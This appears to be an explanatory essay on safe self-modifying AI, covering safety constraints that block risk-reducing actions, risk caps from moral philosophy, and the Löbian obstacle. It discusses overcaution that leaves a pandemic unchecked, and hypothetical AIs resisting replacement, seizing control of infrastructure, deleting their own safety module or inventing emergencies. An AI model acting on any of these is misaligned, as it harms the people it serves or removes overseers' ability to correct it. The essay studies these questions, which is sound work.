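# Safe self-modification designs that keep an AI able to take risk-reducing actions

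## What must a self-modifying AI preserve, and what must it still be able to do?

A self-modifying AI can change its own program or build the program that replaces it. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1959 how a good enough machine could design a better one, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery* (2013). Good thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

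An AI that redesigns itself may lose the goal it was given, so researchers have proposed rules about which redesigns and actions it may choose. But an AI under strict rules might be unable to help with dangers unrelated to it, such as war and engineered disease. Safe self-modification is the problem of keeping an AI safe as it changes while leaving it free enough to help with these other dangers.

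### The basic terms

*Self-modification* means that an AI changes its own code or parameters, or builds the system that replaces it. (Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network responds.) A small example is a program that replaces its slow list-sorting routine with a faster one. A large example is an AI that designs, trains and installs a new model to do its job. The engineering is very different, but in both cases the resulting system may pursue different goals or lack a safeguard that the old one had.

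An AI's *successor* is the version that runs after a self-modification. It can be the same program with a few lines changed, such as a new sorting routine, or a newly trained model.

Companies already use AI for part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging. Claude also runs experiments towards goals that people set, but Anthropic still finds large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. By August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. It did not work fully on its own in any area that Anthropic measured. The newest outside check is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published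 on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed some 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

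An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one. A war that killed a hundred million people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be one. It helps to divide existential risk by origin into *outside risk*, which would exist if the AI did nothing, and *own risk*, which the AI's action or rewrite would cause.

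A *safety constraint* is a rule that forbids certain actions or rewrites regardless of their expected benefit. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post gave the example of an AI that controls a robotic arm inside a box. The box holds ingredients and tools for baking a cake, and a big red button that kills a puppy. The AI's planning module proposes courses of action, and a "puppy safety module" vetoes any with a non-negligible probability of pressing the button, however good the cake would be. When the safety module cannot predict accurately, it errs on the side of refusal, so it rejects throwing a whisk at the wall because the whisk could bounce anywhere. If the designer had instead used a penalty, subtracting points for endangering the puppy, the AI would accept the danger for a good enough cake.

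The *default action* is what the AI does when its constraint approves none of the possible actions, and it is usually to do nothing. If the module vetoed every plan for the cake, the arm would stay where it was. The planner lists the possible actions and ranks them by expected benefit. The constraint then removes the forbidden ones, and the AI takes the best action left, or the default action if none are left.

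### Two demands on one design

A self-modifying AI must remain safe through every rewrite, as the second half of the puppy example shows. The cakes turn out badly, so the designers let the AI edit a copy of its own code and then replace the whole program with the edited copy. The safety module must still approve each edit, but nothing else limits what an edit may contain. An edit could improve the recipe planner, but it could also alter, bypass or delete the safety module.

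A mistaken rewrite affects every decision that comes after it, whereas an ordinary mistake, such as a clumsy swing of the arm, does its damage once. Another participant in the same discussion concluded that a self-modifying AI therefore has to predict its own behaviour far more reliably than a person does. People can misjudge how they would act in one situation and still be right on average. A rewrite leaves less room for such errors, and it may damage the check that would have caught the next mistake.

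Anthropic describes a version of this danger for its own models. The rare cases of misalignment in today's systems (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) could accumulate over successive generations, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people can no longer control the models. Anthropic also describes other possibilities, including that the models prove well enough aligned to find safety methods that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they find none. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that if each model speeds up work on the next, each round leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build another.

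In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Ben Goertzel distinguishes two senses of alignment. An AI is aligned in the "warm" sense if it shares human goals, and in the "cold" sense if it never does something horrible to its human creators, whatever else it wants. Goertzel thinks nearly every serious argument about AI catastrophe needs only the cold sense. A self-modifying AI could therefore change its tastes, methods and even ultimate purpose and still count as safe. But an AI that is safe only in the cold sense has no particular reason to help anyone, so Goertzel also asks for a disposition to help.

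The AI must also still be able to act against dangers it did not create, since reducing such dangers is part of what people hope to get from self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Jeff Clune, a co-founder of the company Recursive Superintelligence, lists harms he hopes such systems will relieve, including childhood leukaemia, Alzheimer's disease, climate change and the mass extinction of species, none of which were caused by AI. Clune concedes that the risks of the technology are tremendous and judges that the benefits outweigh them, though he gives no estimate of either. Most of his examples also fall well short of existential risk, so his essay supports the general point that failing to act can let serious harms continue, but does not show that it would ever threaten human survival.

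Computer security gives a more immediate example. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its Claude Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in widely important software. The flaws already existed, and attackers could have found them too. A rule barring the model from other people's code would have prevented one kind of accident but left the flaws in place. Anthropic makes a related point about pauses in AI development. It would like the world to have the option to pause, but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

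### How a design can meet one demand and fail the other

Either demand is easy to satisfy alone. An AI can keep whatever safety it started with by never rewriting itself and never acting. If it instead accepts every promising upgrade, it may soon be able to deal with almost any danger, as long as it still aims to. A thought experiment from the discussion under Muehlhauser's post shows how the same AI could end up in either position.

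Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the mathematics of self-modification with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed a thought experiment to Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who doubted the value of that mathematics. In it, someone makes a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a program that reproduces his brain closely enough to think as he does. The emulation needs to become far more intelligent to save the world, which is its goal, so it works through billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

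Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might accept the changes and end up with very different values, or stop functioning altogether. If it kept functioning, it could have all the ability it wanted to stop a catastrophe but no longer care about doing so. Or it might think hard about how much confidence each change requires, find that it cannot reach that level, and reject most of them. It would then keep its values but would not be much better able to save the world than Steinhardt was.

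A simple calculation (not Fallenstein's) shows why the middle ground is narrow. If each rewrite has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the emulation's values, the probability that they survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. At an error rate of one in a million per rewrite, a billion rewrites would produce about a thousand expected corruptions, with practically no chance of avoiding all of them. To have a 99% chance of keeping its values, the emulation would have to stop after about ten thousand rewrites, or reduce the error rate to one in a hundred billion to complete all billion. The calculation overstates the risk if a later version can notice and repair an earlier version's mistake, and understates it if one corrupted rewrite makes the next more likely.

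Fallenstein concluded that only formally verified proofs could give enough confidence for most of the changes. Steinhardt disagreed, replying that an AI chooses which rewrites to propose, so it can keep to those whose effects are easy to check, and that existing methods of program analysis already handle fairly complex systems this way. He granted that his approach would reject some safe rewrites, but thought the loss tolerable. Whether it is tolerable depends on what the AI needs the rewrites for. Someone who wants a faster sorting routine can do without one that is hard to check, but an emulation that has to outpace a catastrophe may not be able to. Neither researcher had a working system to test this on.

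### Four options and their risks

The conflict is easier to follow with numbers. The case below is fictitious, and so are its percentages; they describe no real system.

An AI faces a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from a source it had no part in, such as an engineered pandemic. It has four options. For each, the table lists the outside risk that remains, the own risk that the option adds, and the total.

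| Option | Outside risk remaining | Own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| DEFEND | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| REWRITE, THEN DEFEND | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| SEIZE CONTROL | 0% | 18% | 18% |

The world can end only once, so the example treats the two kinds of catastrophe as mutually exclusive and adds their probabilities. If they were independent, the totals would be slightly lower (8.92% for DEFEND, for instance), but the options would rank in the same order. The example also assumes that the AI knows the correct percentages. A real AI would have only estimates, which could be badly wrong.

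WAIT is the default action, in which the AI does nothing and the pandemic remains as likely as before. WAIT's own risk is zero by definition, because the AI has neither acted nor rewritten anything. This does not make waiting safe, since WAIT has the highest total risk in the table, at 20%.

Under DEFEND, the AI uses its existing abilities to watch for outbreaks and help design vaccines, which reduces the outside risk from 20% to 8%. However, there is a 1% chance that the AI itself causes a catastrophe, perhaps by mishandling a laboratory that people have given it access to. The net reduction in risk is about 11 percentage points.

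In REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, the AI first builds a successor that is better at biology, and the successor does the defending. Outside risk falls to 3%, five points lower than under DEFEND. Own risk rises by one point to 2%, because defending is still hazardous and the rewrite might also have damaged the successor's values in the way Fallenstein feared for the emulation. The total of 5% is the lowest of the four.

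SEIZE CONTROL means that the AI takes command of everything that could cause a catastrophe, including laboratories, weapons, power grids, and the computers that run other AIs. No outside risk remains, because nobody else could end the world. But the AI's own risk is now 18%, because any flaw in its aims would take effect everywhere at once and no one could correct it. Part of that 18% covers outcomes in which nobody dies but people can never regain control of their future, which might mean they have lost their prospects for good. The total is still two percentage points lower than for WAIT.

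The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the options are compared by total risk or by own risk. From lowest to highest total risk, the order is REWRITE, THEN DEFEND; DEFEND; SEIZE CONTROL; WAIT. By own risk alone, WAIT moves from last place to first, and REWRITE, THEN DEFEND drops to third. A safety constraint that covers only the harm an AI might cause is based on own risk. This leads to the blocking objection, which is that such a constraint can forbid the actions that would lower existential risk.

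## How can a safety constraint stop an AI from reducing existential risk?

In the four-option example, a strict enough constraint forbids DEFEND because that option carries a 1% risk of its own, even though it would cut the total risk from 20% to 9%.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, comes close to stating this objection. He considers an AI that follows a moral code and a set of absolute safety rules, such as a rule never to kill people. The AI does what the code recommends unless that would break a safety rule, in which case it takes the best act that breaks none. If the rules forbid every act with a nonzero probability of serious harm, the AI cannot act at all, because virtually every act has such a probability. D'Alessandro concludes that adding prohibitions to a moral code is not an easy way to make an AI safe. The blocking objection adds that an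 AI that cannot act also cannot reduce the outside risk.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises the same difficulty for people. Suppose it is wrong to punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. A court that demanded certainty of guilt would never convict anyone, but one that accepted anything less would almost certainly punish an innocent person over enough trials. The ban may therefore rule out any working system of criminal justice.

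Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, also argue that safety measures can make things worse, but for a different reason. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands lets her climb higher, so she falls further. If AI is certain to fail at some point, and its failures get worse as it grows more powerful, then a measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure more harmful. The blocking objection applies even if the AI never fails, because a constraint that always works perfectly could still stop the AI from preventing a deadly pandemic.

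### The argument and its premises

The objection can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. There is outside risk.
2. The AI could lower it.
3. Every act that would lower it carries some own risk, or nobody can show that it carries none.
4. The constraint forbids acts that carry own risk, and acts that nobody can show to be free of it.
5. So the constraint forbids everything the AI could do to lower outside risk. The AI takes the default action, and the outside risk remains.

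The same reasoning applies to self-modification. An AI may be unable to reduce existential risk until it has improved itself, and the improvement may carry its own risk. The constraint then forbids both the improvement and the risk-reducing actions it would make possible.

The hypothetical puppy safety module shows how a safety constraint can stop an AI from reducing existential risk. The module vetoes any plan that might press the fatal button. The commenter who invented it stipulated that the goddess Athena had debugged the module, its compilers and its hardware, so the problem does not come from a programming error.

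We can extend the commenter's example by adding a fire. The box starts to burn while the arm is mixing batter, and the only extinguisher hangs beside the red button. If the fire keeps burning, it has a 60% chance of killing the puppy. The extinguisher would certainly put it out, but reaching for it carries a 2% chance of knocking the button. Reaching for the extinguisher would therefore cut the puppy's risk of death from 60% to 2%. The module vetoes the plan because it checks only for the risk of pressing the button, and 2% is not negligible, so the arm stays still and the puppy's risk remains at 60%.

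Suppose next that a better motor routine would reduce the chance of a slip to one in a million, a risk the module would accept. The AI can edit its own code, so it could write and install the routine. Whether the module approves depends on how far ahead it checks. If it checks only whether the installation itself presses the button, it will approve almost any edit, including one that deletes the module. If it checks everything the edited program might later do, it must predict the behavior of a program that has never run, and its rule is to refuse whenever it cannot predict accurately.

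In the original discussion, one participant expected the module to refuse self-modifications because the designers had not had them in mind, leaving the AI "safe but unable to improve itself in effective ways". The commenter doubted this and asked whether the module would reject a change from bubble sort, a slow method of sorting a list, to merge sort, a faster one. It probably would not have to, since a check could show that both methods return the same list for every input. The motor routine is a harder case because it is meant to make the arm move differently, and a check that the new program behaves like the old one would reject it.

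### Which premises can be denied?

Few people would deny that there is some outside risk, since nuclear weapons and engineered diseases exist whatever any AI does. The size of that risk matters more, because the objection applies only where an act would remove more risk than it adds. If the pandemic risk were only 0.5% to begin with, removing all of it would not justify DEFEND's own risk of 1%, and it would be right for the constraint to rule out the attempt.

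Another possible reply is that the AI isn't needed because people could act themselves, as a bystander could pick up the extinguisher. This can make the objection much weaker, but the figure for outside risk should already account for anything people would do on their own. If a public-health campaign would reduce the pandemic risk to 9% without the AI's help, the table should list 9% for WAIT, not 20%. Waiting would then be as good as DEFEND and only four points worse than REWRITE, THEN DEFEND.

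The reply is weaker when the AI is much better at the work than people are, which is the usual reason for building it. People can also have laboratory accidents, which a constraint on the AI does not prevent. As a compromise, the AI could advise while people do the work. But advice can be wrong or dangerous, so a constraint that tolerates no risk from the AI's own actions also forbids giving advice.

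The claim that every useful act carries its own risk is well supported if "risk" means any nonzero probability of harm. D'Alessandro points out that every action influences many later events, some of them harmful. Huemer argues that, on anyone's evidence, nearly any claim about the world has some probability of being true, including the claim that a given act will have some terrible effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which is permissible even though it carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian.

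These examples mostly concern ordinary harm. Far fewer acts have any real chance of ending humanity, and driving to the airport has none worth worrying about. Huemer accepts that it could be reasonable to ban every act with any chance of having a certain feature, if most acts have no chance of having it. He considers one candidate, the doctrine of double effect, which says it is always wrong to harm the innocent intentionally but not always wrong to harm them as a foreseen side effect. A pilot may not know whether a bomb will kill civilians but may be sure that he doesn't intend it to.

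A rule that an AI must never intend a catastrophe would permit DEFEND, because an AI that causes a catastrophe by mishandling a laboratory does not intend to cause one. It would also permit careless rewrites that unintentionally ruin a successor's values. The rule therefore avoids blocking risk-reducing actions by giving up protection against accidents. It also depends on knowing what the AI intends, and Huemer reports that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith doubt whether even people can be completely certain of their own intentions.

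The last reply is that inaction is not safe either. Taken literally, a ban on every risk of catastrophe would forbid both fighting a pandemic and waiting for it, leaving the AI no permissible option. Constraints normally avoid this by distinguishing the harm an agent causes from the harm it allows. Many philosophers accept some version of this distinction, since it explains why a doctor may not kill one patient for organs that would save three others. The distinction gives WAIT an own risk of zero, so the constraint always permits at least one option. Designs that compare acting with not acting are meant to change how this risk is counted.

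### Applying three constraints to the four options

How much a constraint blocks depends on what it measures and where it sets the limit. The table applies three constraints to the fictitious pandemic.

| Constraint | Options it approves | What the AI does | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that no catastrophe will happen | None | WAIT, as the default action | 20% |
| Own risk of at most 0.5% | WAIT | WAIT | 20% |
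| Total risk of at most 4% | None | WAIT, as the default action | 20% |

Each of the four options leaves some risk of catastrophe, so nobody can prove that any of them will avoid one. WAIT fails the test too, but the AI still waits because waiting is its default. If the proof had to cover only catastrophes that the AI would cause, WAIT would pass, and the AI would still wait.

The 4% cap on total risk counts the pandemic as well as the AI's own mistakes, but no option meets it, since even the best carries a 5% risk. D'Alessandro points out that caps in general sort acts into permitted and prohibited but give no reason to prefer one prohibited act to another. An AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction should choose the thousand deaths, but a cap alone gives it no reason to. In the table, the AI falls back on the default action, which happens to be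 the riskiest option.

Raising the cap on own risk from 0.5% to 1% would allow DEFEND and bring the total down to 9%. Moving the cap from just 0.99% to 1% therefore more than halves the risk to humanity. A cap of 2% would allow REWRITE, THEN DEFEND, for a total of 5%. Critics of caps in moral philosophy object that any particular number is arbitrary, and here the arbitrary choice has very large effects.

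Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* derives a non-arbitrary threshold from stochastic dominance, a principle that rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In simple cases, where one option is certainly permissible and the other may break an absolute rule, this forbids the risky option once the chance of breaking the rule is 50% or more. Tarsney presents the result as a minimum standard and grants that it looks too lax for serious wrongs, such as a judge punishing an innocent person. It is certainly too lax for existential risk, where a 50% cap would allow SEIZE CONTROL at 18%.

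Another repair replaces the cap with rounding. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes that an AI estimate how badly each act is expected to violate its duties, based on probability and seriousness, and round the estimate to the nearest multiple of some number *n*. The AI then picks the act with the smallest rounded violation and uses expected value to break ties. Barrington does not discuss the four options, but if we use their own risks as the estimates, these are 0, 1, 2 and 18. If *n* is 5, they round to 0, 0, 0 and 20, so the AI rejects SEIZE CONTROL and chooses among the other three by expected value, which favours REWRITE, THEN DEFEND. If *n* is 1, rounding changes nothing and the AI waits. Unlike a bare cap, rounding ranks forbidden acts, but someone still has to choose *n*.

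The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a third approach, which gives up the sharp limit. It caps the value of doing good and counts breaking the rule as a loss larger than that cap. In its example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No benefit can then justify a certain killing, but a large enough benefit can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone innocent.

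In the pandemic example, if preventing a catastrophe earns 100 points and causing one loses 1,000, DEFEND gains an expected 12 points and loses 10, while REWRITE, THEN DEFEND gains 17 and loses 20. The AI therefore chooses DEFEND and accepts a total risk of 9%, although REWRITE, THEN DEFEND would have reduced it to 5%. This is much better than waiting, but the rewrite is still blocked because the calculation counts a catastrophe that the AI causes ten times as heavily as one that it fails to prevent, even though the same people die in both.

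### Acts that pass separately and fail together

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) illustrates a further problem with capping the risk of each act. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. You may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately, but you must never kill one who is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell whether either skier knows about it.

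Suppose the rule permits a shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%, and each of the two skiers independently has an 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits each shot on its own but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15%.

The problem gets worse if a marksman could hit both skiers with one bullet. If the cap applies to each act, the marksman is allowed to kill both with two bullets but not with one, and the number of bullets cannot sensibly make a moral difference.

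An AI that does more than one thing would face the same problem. Suppose it may take any act that has at most a 1% chance of itself causing a catastrophe, and it starts three projects against separate dangers, each with a 0.9% chance of doing so. Together the three projects have a 2.7% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a hundred such projects would have a 60% chance. A cap on each project's risk permits nearly any total risk if the pieces are small enough, while a cap on the total allows only one of the three projects, even though each is worth doing. The problem is especially serious for self-modification, because a large rewrite can usually be divided into many small edits, like the billions of changes that Fallenstein imagined for Steinhardt's emulation.

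Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch try to defend caps by suggesting a limit on the risk to each person instead of the risk of harming anyone. Shooting both skiers is then permissible, because neither faces more than an 8% risk of wrongful death. Huemer objects that this would favour exposing a great many people to a risk just under the limit, perhaps making it certain that someone suffers, over exposing one person to a risk just above it. The suggestion also doesn't help with extinction, because an event that kills everyone exposes each person to the same risk as humanity as a whole.

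Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately, without asking whether a series of choices is too risky. Firing one bullet at two skiers then counts as two choices if you could have shot them one at a time. Otherwise it is a single choice, and the cap forbids it. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but defends it as the least bad position for someone who believes in absolute rules. This solution would be dangerous for an AI, because a thousand independent acts with a 1% risk each are almost certain to cause at least one disaster. Tarsney uses the same series in an argument against absolutism.

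Barrington suggests instead that the more risk an agent has already taken, the less it may take next. Tarsney rejects a lifetime "moral risk budget" because it would forbid one person from making a rescue that someone who had taken less risk would be allowed to make. Neither philosopher discusses what happens to an AI's budget when the AI rewrites itself. If the successor starts with a fresh budget, the AI can escape the limit by rewriting itself. If the successor inherits what is left, the budget eventually runs out, and some later version must stand by during a catastrophe because of risks its predecessors took.

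Better information can also change what a cap permits. In an example from Barrington, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If that chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody is in danger. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but may take a 1% risk of killing, so he should pull the trigger, since it might save many people. Yet he already knows that he would refuse if he learned whether the chamber in position was loaded. If it was, his duty would forbid pulling the trigger, and if it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten her.

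Barrington accepts this result, arguing that a duty binds Ronnie only when the risk of breaking it is high enough. If an AI followed the same rule, an investigation could make a permitted rescue forbidden without changing the danger.

### Does following rules make an AI safe?

D'Alessandro doubts that moral rules would reliably keep an AI from doing harm, a benefit for which a designer might accept some lost opportunities. He discusses deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone, and that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

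These principles can support doing almost nothing. D'Alessandro reports an argument to this effect by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill, who wanted to press deontologists to revise their views. Ordinary acts slightly change when people conceive children, and so change which people come to exist. Someone who holds up traffic for a minute may therefore help cause every later harm that some new person suffers or inflicts. The same act also helps cause many benefits, but these don't make up for the harms if harms count for much more. Someone who stays at home merely allows harms that other people cause, so the safest course is to do as little as possible. An AI that reasoned like this would choose WAIT even if nobody had given it a cap.

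D'Alessandro worries more that such an AI might harm people rather than stay idle. It may expect people to use it, or a later version, to help settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. If it regards creating beings who will suffer as a serious wrong, it has a reason to prevent its own involvement. Some deontologists think a person should commit a smaller number of wrongs now to avoid committing a larger number later. On that view, killing or disabling the ten billion or so people alive could look better than helping to create 10²³ or more new beings. The AI might also try persuasion or sterilisation if it judged those permissible.

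This matters for self-modification because the AI has to decide whether its successor's acts are its own. D'Alessandro compares a limited modification to brain surgery. Someone who expected to wake from an operation as a sadistic murderer would feel some responsibility for preventing the murders. Similarly, an AI might feel bound to stop people from replacing it with a less scrupulous version. That would be dangerous because people need to be able to correct the system.

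The disaster happens only if the AI counts bringing people into existence as harming them, accepts that it may do wrong now to avoid doing more wrong later, and has the power to act on its conclusion. D'Alessandro claims only that an AI governed by standard deontology need not be especially safe. Where the danger is great enough, he would put safety ahead of morality, partly because people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction. The blocking objection counts against this argument, because nobody would be left to reverse a safety measure that let a pandemic kill everyone.

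D'Alessandro also remarks that people would probably replace an AI that ignored many of their requests. They could also replace a heavily constrained AI in an emergency. People who are afraid of a pandemic might switch to a system that helps them, and that system might help because it has weaker safeguards.

### Drastic proposals as evidence of misalignment

Barrington had made the case for absolute constraints a year earlier. He imagines an AI called Aidan that wants to kill millions of innocent people. It is much more likely that Aidan's goals are flawed than that it has correctly concluded the killings would be for the best, because people are far more confident that they do not want millions killed than that they have built Aidan properly. Prohibiting such acts should therefore improve Aidan's behaviour, provided the wording leaves no equally bad loophole.

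Barrington gives no numbers, but Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose that 1% of a million AIs are misaligned, and that one in ten of those would propose some drastic act, such as seizing control of every laboratory and power grid. Suppose also that the act is so rarely right that only one aligned AI in 10,000 would propose it. Then 1,000 of the 10,000 misaligned AIs propose it, as do 99 of the 990,000 aligned ones. Someone who hears the proposal should raise their probability that the AI is misaligned from 1% to 91%.

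The result depends on how often an aligned AI would propose the same thing. The table repeats the calculation for two other invented cases.

| Proposal | Misaligned AIs that make it | Aligned AIs that make it | Chance that the AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic act in normal times | 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| Drastic act in an emergency, when it is right one time in 100 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
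| Help with vaccines, which half of each group would offer | 5,000 | 495,000 | 1% |

Aligned and misaligned AIs are equally likely to offer help with vaccines, so such an offer is no evidence of whether an AI is aligned. Barrington's argument therefore supports a ban on extreme acts such as SEIZE CONTROL, but not a cap on the AI's own risk that is low enough to forbid DEFEND.

In an emergency, a drastic proposal from an AI may be worth considering. Suppose a misaligned AI that took control would certainly cause a catastrophe, and an aligned one would certainly eliminate a 20% risk of catastrophe from other sources. People should then agree only if the chance of misalignment is below 20%, so at 9% they should agree. But an emergency is also a good opportunity for a misaligned AI, which might exaggerate or invent the danger. If 90% of misaligned AIs would make the proposal in an emergency,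 the chance that the AI making it is misaligned rises from 9% to 48%, and people should refuse.

The same test works for some rewrites. An AI that proposes to delete its own safety module gives people strong reason to distrust it, because an aligned AI would seldom propose this. A proposal to sort lists faster gives them no such reason. Most rewrites that would make an AI better at stopping a pandemic are more like the faster sorting routine, since an AI with almost any goal would have reason to learn more biology. Proposing such a rewrite is little evidence of whether it is safe, so someone has to examine the new code.

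## Can an AI prove that its next version is safe?

The strictest way to examine new code is to require a mathematical proof that it is safe. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a short program can check it. A proof can cover every input a program might receive, while a test covers only the cases someone tried.

In MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Fallenstein explains that an AI's early rewrite of itself has to keep working after the AI has become far more intelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having such an AI's resources, so the AI must reason abstractly about situations it cannot try out.

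### A suggester and a verifier

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an AI with two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester searches for good actions. It is intelligent but not fully trusted by its designers, so it must provide a proof with every action. The verifier only checks proofs, and the AI takes the action if the proof is valid. If the proof contains a mistake, or the suggester finds nothing, the AI takes a default action. They mention "do nothing" as a possible default because it is at least unlikely to destroy the world.

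Every action in this design, including a rewrite, determines both what the AI does in the world, such as moving a robot's arm, and which program runs next. Keeping the current program also counts as choosing a successor.

In the simplest version, the proof must show that the action will have a good outcome, however the designers define "good". The verifier in Fallenstein and Soares's paper instead requires a proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's. The same obstacle arises in both, and the simple version is easier to follow.

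The design is attractive because its safety does not depend on the suggester. If the axioms are true, there is no valid proof that a harmful action is good, so the verifier will reject such an action even if the suggester is malicious. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier proposed a very similar design called the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement.

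### Why the AI cannot check each of its successor's acts

An AI cannot check a more intelligent successor the way it would check a new sorting routine. If the AI could work out in advance everything the successor would do, it could already make all of the successor's decisions itself, and the successor would be no smarter.

A programmer cannot predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than she does, but she can prove that it will never make an illegal move, because the code checks every move against the rules. The AI needs a similar proof that whatever its successor does will be good.

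The obvious argument for the successor's safety is that it will have the same verifier, so it will act only when it has proved that the act is good, and therefore all its acts will be good. If the AI could always reason like this, it could build a successor of the same design, which could build another, and so on. Researchers call this property *tiling*. A design tiles if an AI with that design approves successors that share its safety-relevant features, and those successors do the same.

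Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff found that the obvious argument fails if the AI has to carry it out inside its own proof system. The result is from their paper on tiling, whose draft Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Let *T* be the AI's proof system, for instance ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. "*T* proves *X*" means that a valid proof of *X* exists in *T*. The AI reasons as follows:

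1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is good. The AI can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If *T* proves that an action is good, then it is good.
3. So every action the successor takes will be good.

People who trust *T* will happily accept the second step. But the verifier accepts only proofs in *T*, so the AI must prove the second step in *T* as well. Löb's theorem, which the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible for any system that is consistent and strong enough to do arithmetic:

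If *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*", then *T* proves *X*.

The AI can therefore prove the second step for a particular action only if it can already prove that this action is good. It would have to do this for everything the successor might do, but it can't predict a smarter successor's actions in that much detail. If the designers added the second step to *T* as an axiom covering all actions, *T* would prove that every action is good, including pressing the red button that kills the puppy.

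The proof of the theorem is short. Let *X* be "pressing the button is good", and suppose that *T* proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *X*". Logicians know how to construct a sentence that refers to its own provability, so let *L* be the sentence "if *T* proves *L*, then *X*". The argument then runs:

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Since checking a proof is mechanical, *T* also proves that *T* proves *L*.
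2. *L* and "*T* proves *L*" together imply *X*, so *T* proves *X*.
3. By the assumption about *T*, *X* is then true.
4. So if *T* proves *L*, then *X*. This is the sentence *L* itself, and *T* can carry out the whole argument so far, so *T* proves *L*.
5. *T* therefore also proves that *T* proves *L*, and combining this with *L* gives a proof of *X*.

None of these steps depends on facts about buttons or puppies, so *X* could be any statement. If *X* is "0 = 1", the assumption means that *T* never proves a contradiction. The theorem then yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

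Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named the resulting problem the *Löbian obstacle*. *T* may still be reliable. Someone outside the system can have good reasons to trust ZFC and can use them to argue that the first AI is safe, but the AI cannot repeat that argument about a successor running on ZFC. It therefore rejects a rewrite that leaves the successor free to act on its own proofs, even if people can see that the rewrite is harmless. This is an extreme case of the blocking objection, because the constraint forbids a rewrite that may carry no own risk.

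### Trusting only weaker systems

A proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about a weaker one. Fallenstein and Soares use this to define a sequence of systems. *T*₀ is ZFC, *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and each later system adds the same axiom about the one before it. An AI that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, and so on down the sequence. After seven rewrites the AI is using ZFC and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way.

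Starting at a higher level only delays the end. Mathematicians can define infinitely high levels, but any sequence that keeps going down from one of them must still stop after finitely many steps.

Even a billion levels could run out. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the program unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so the AI may use up a level whenever it justifies an action by relying on its own later decisions. At an illustrative rate of one such decision a second, a billion levels would last about 32 years.

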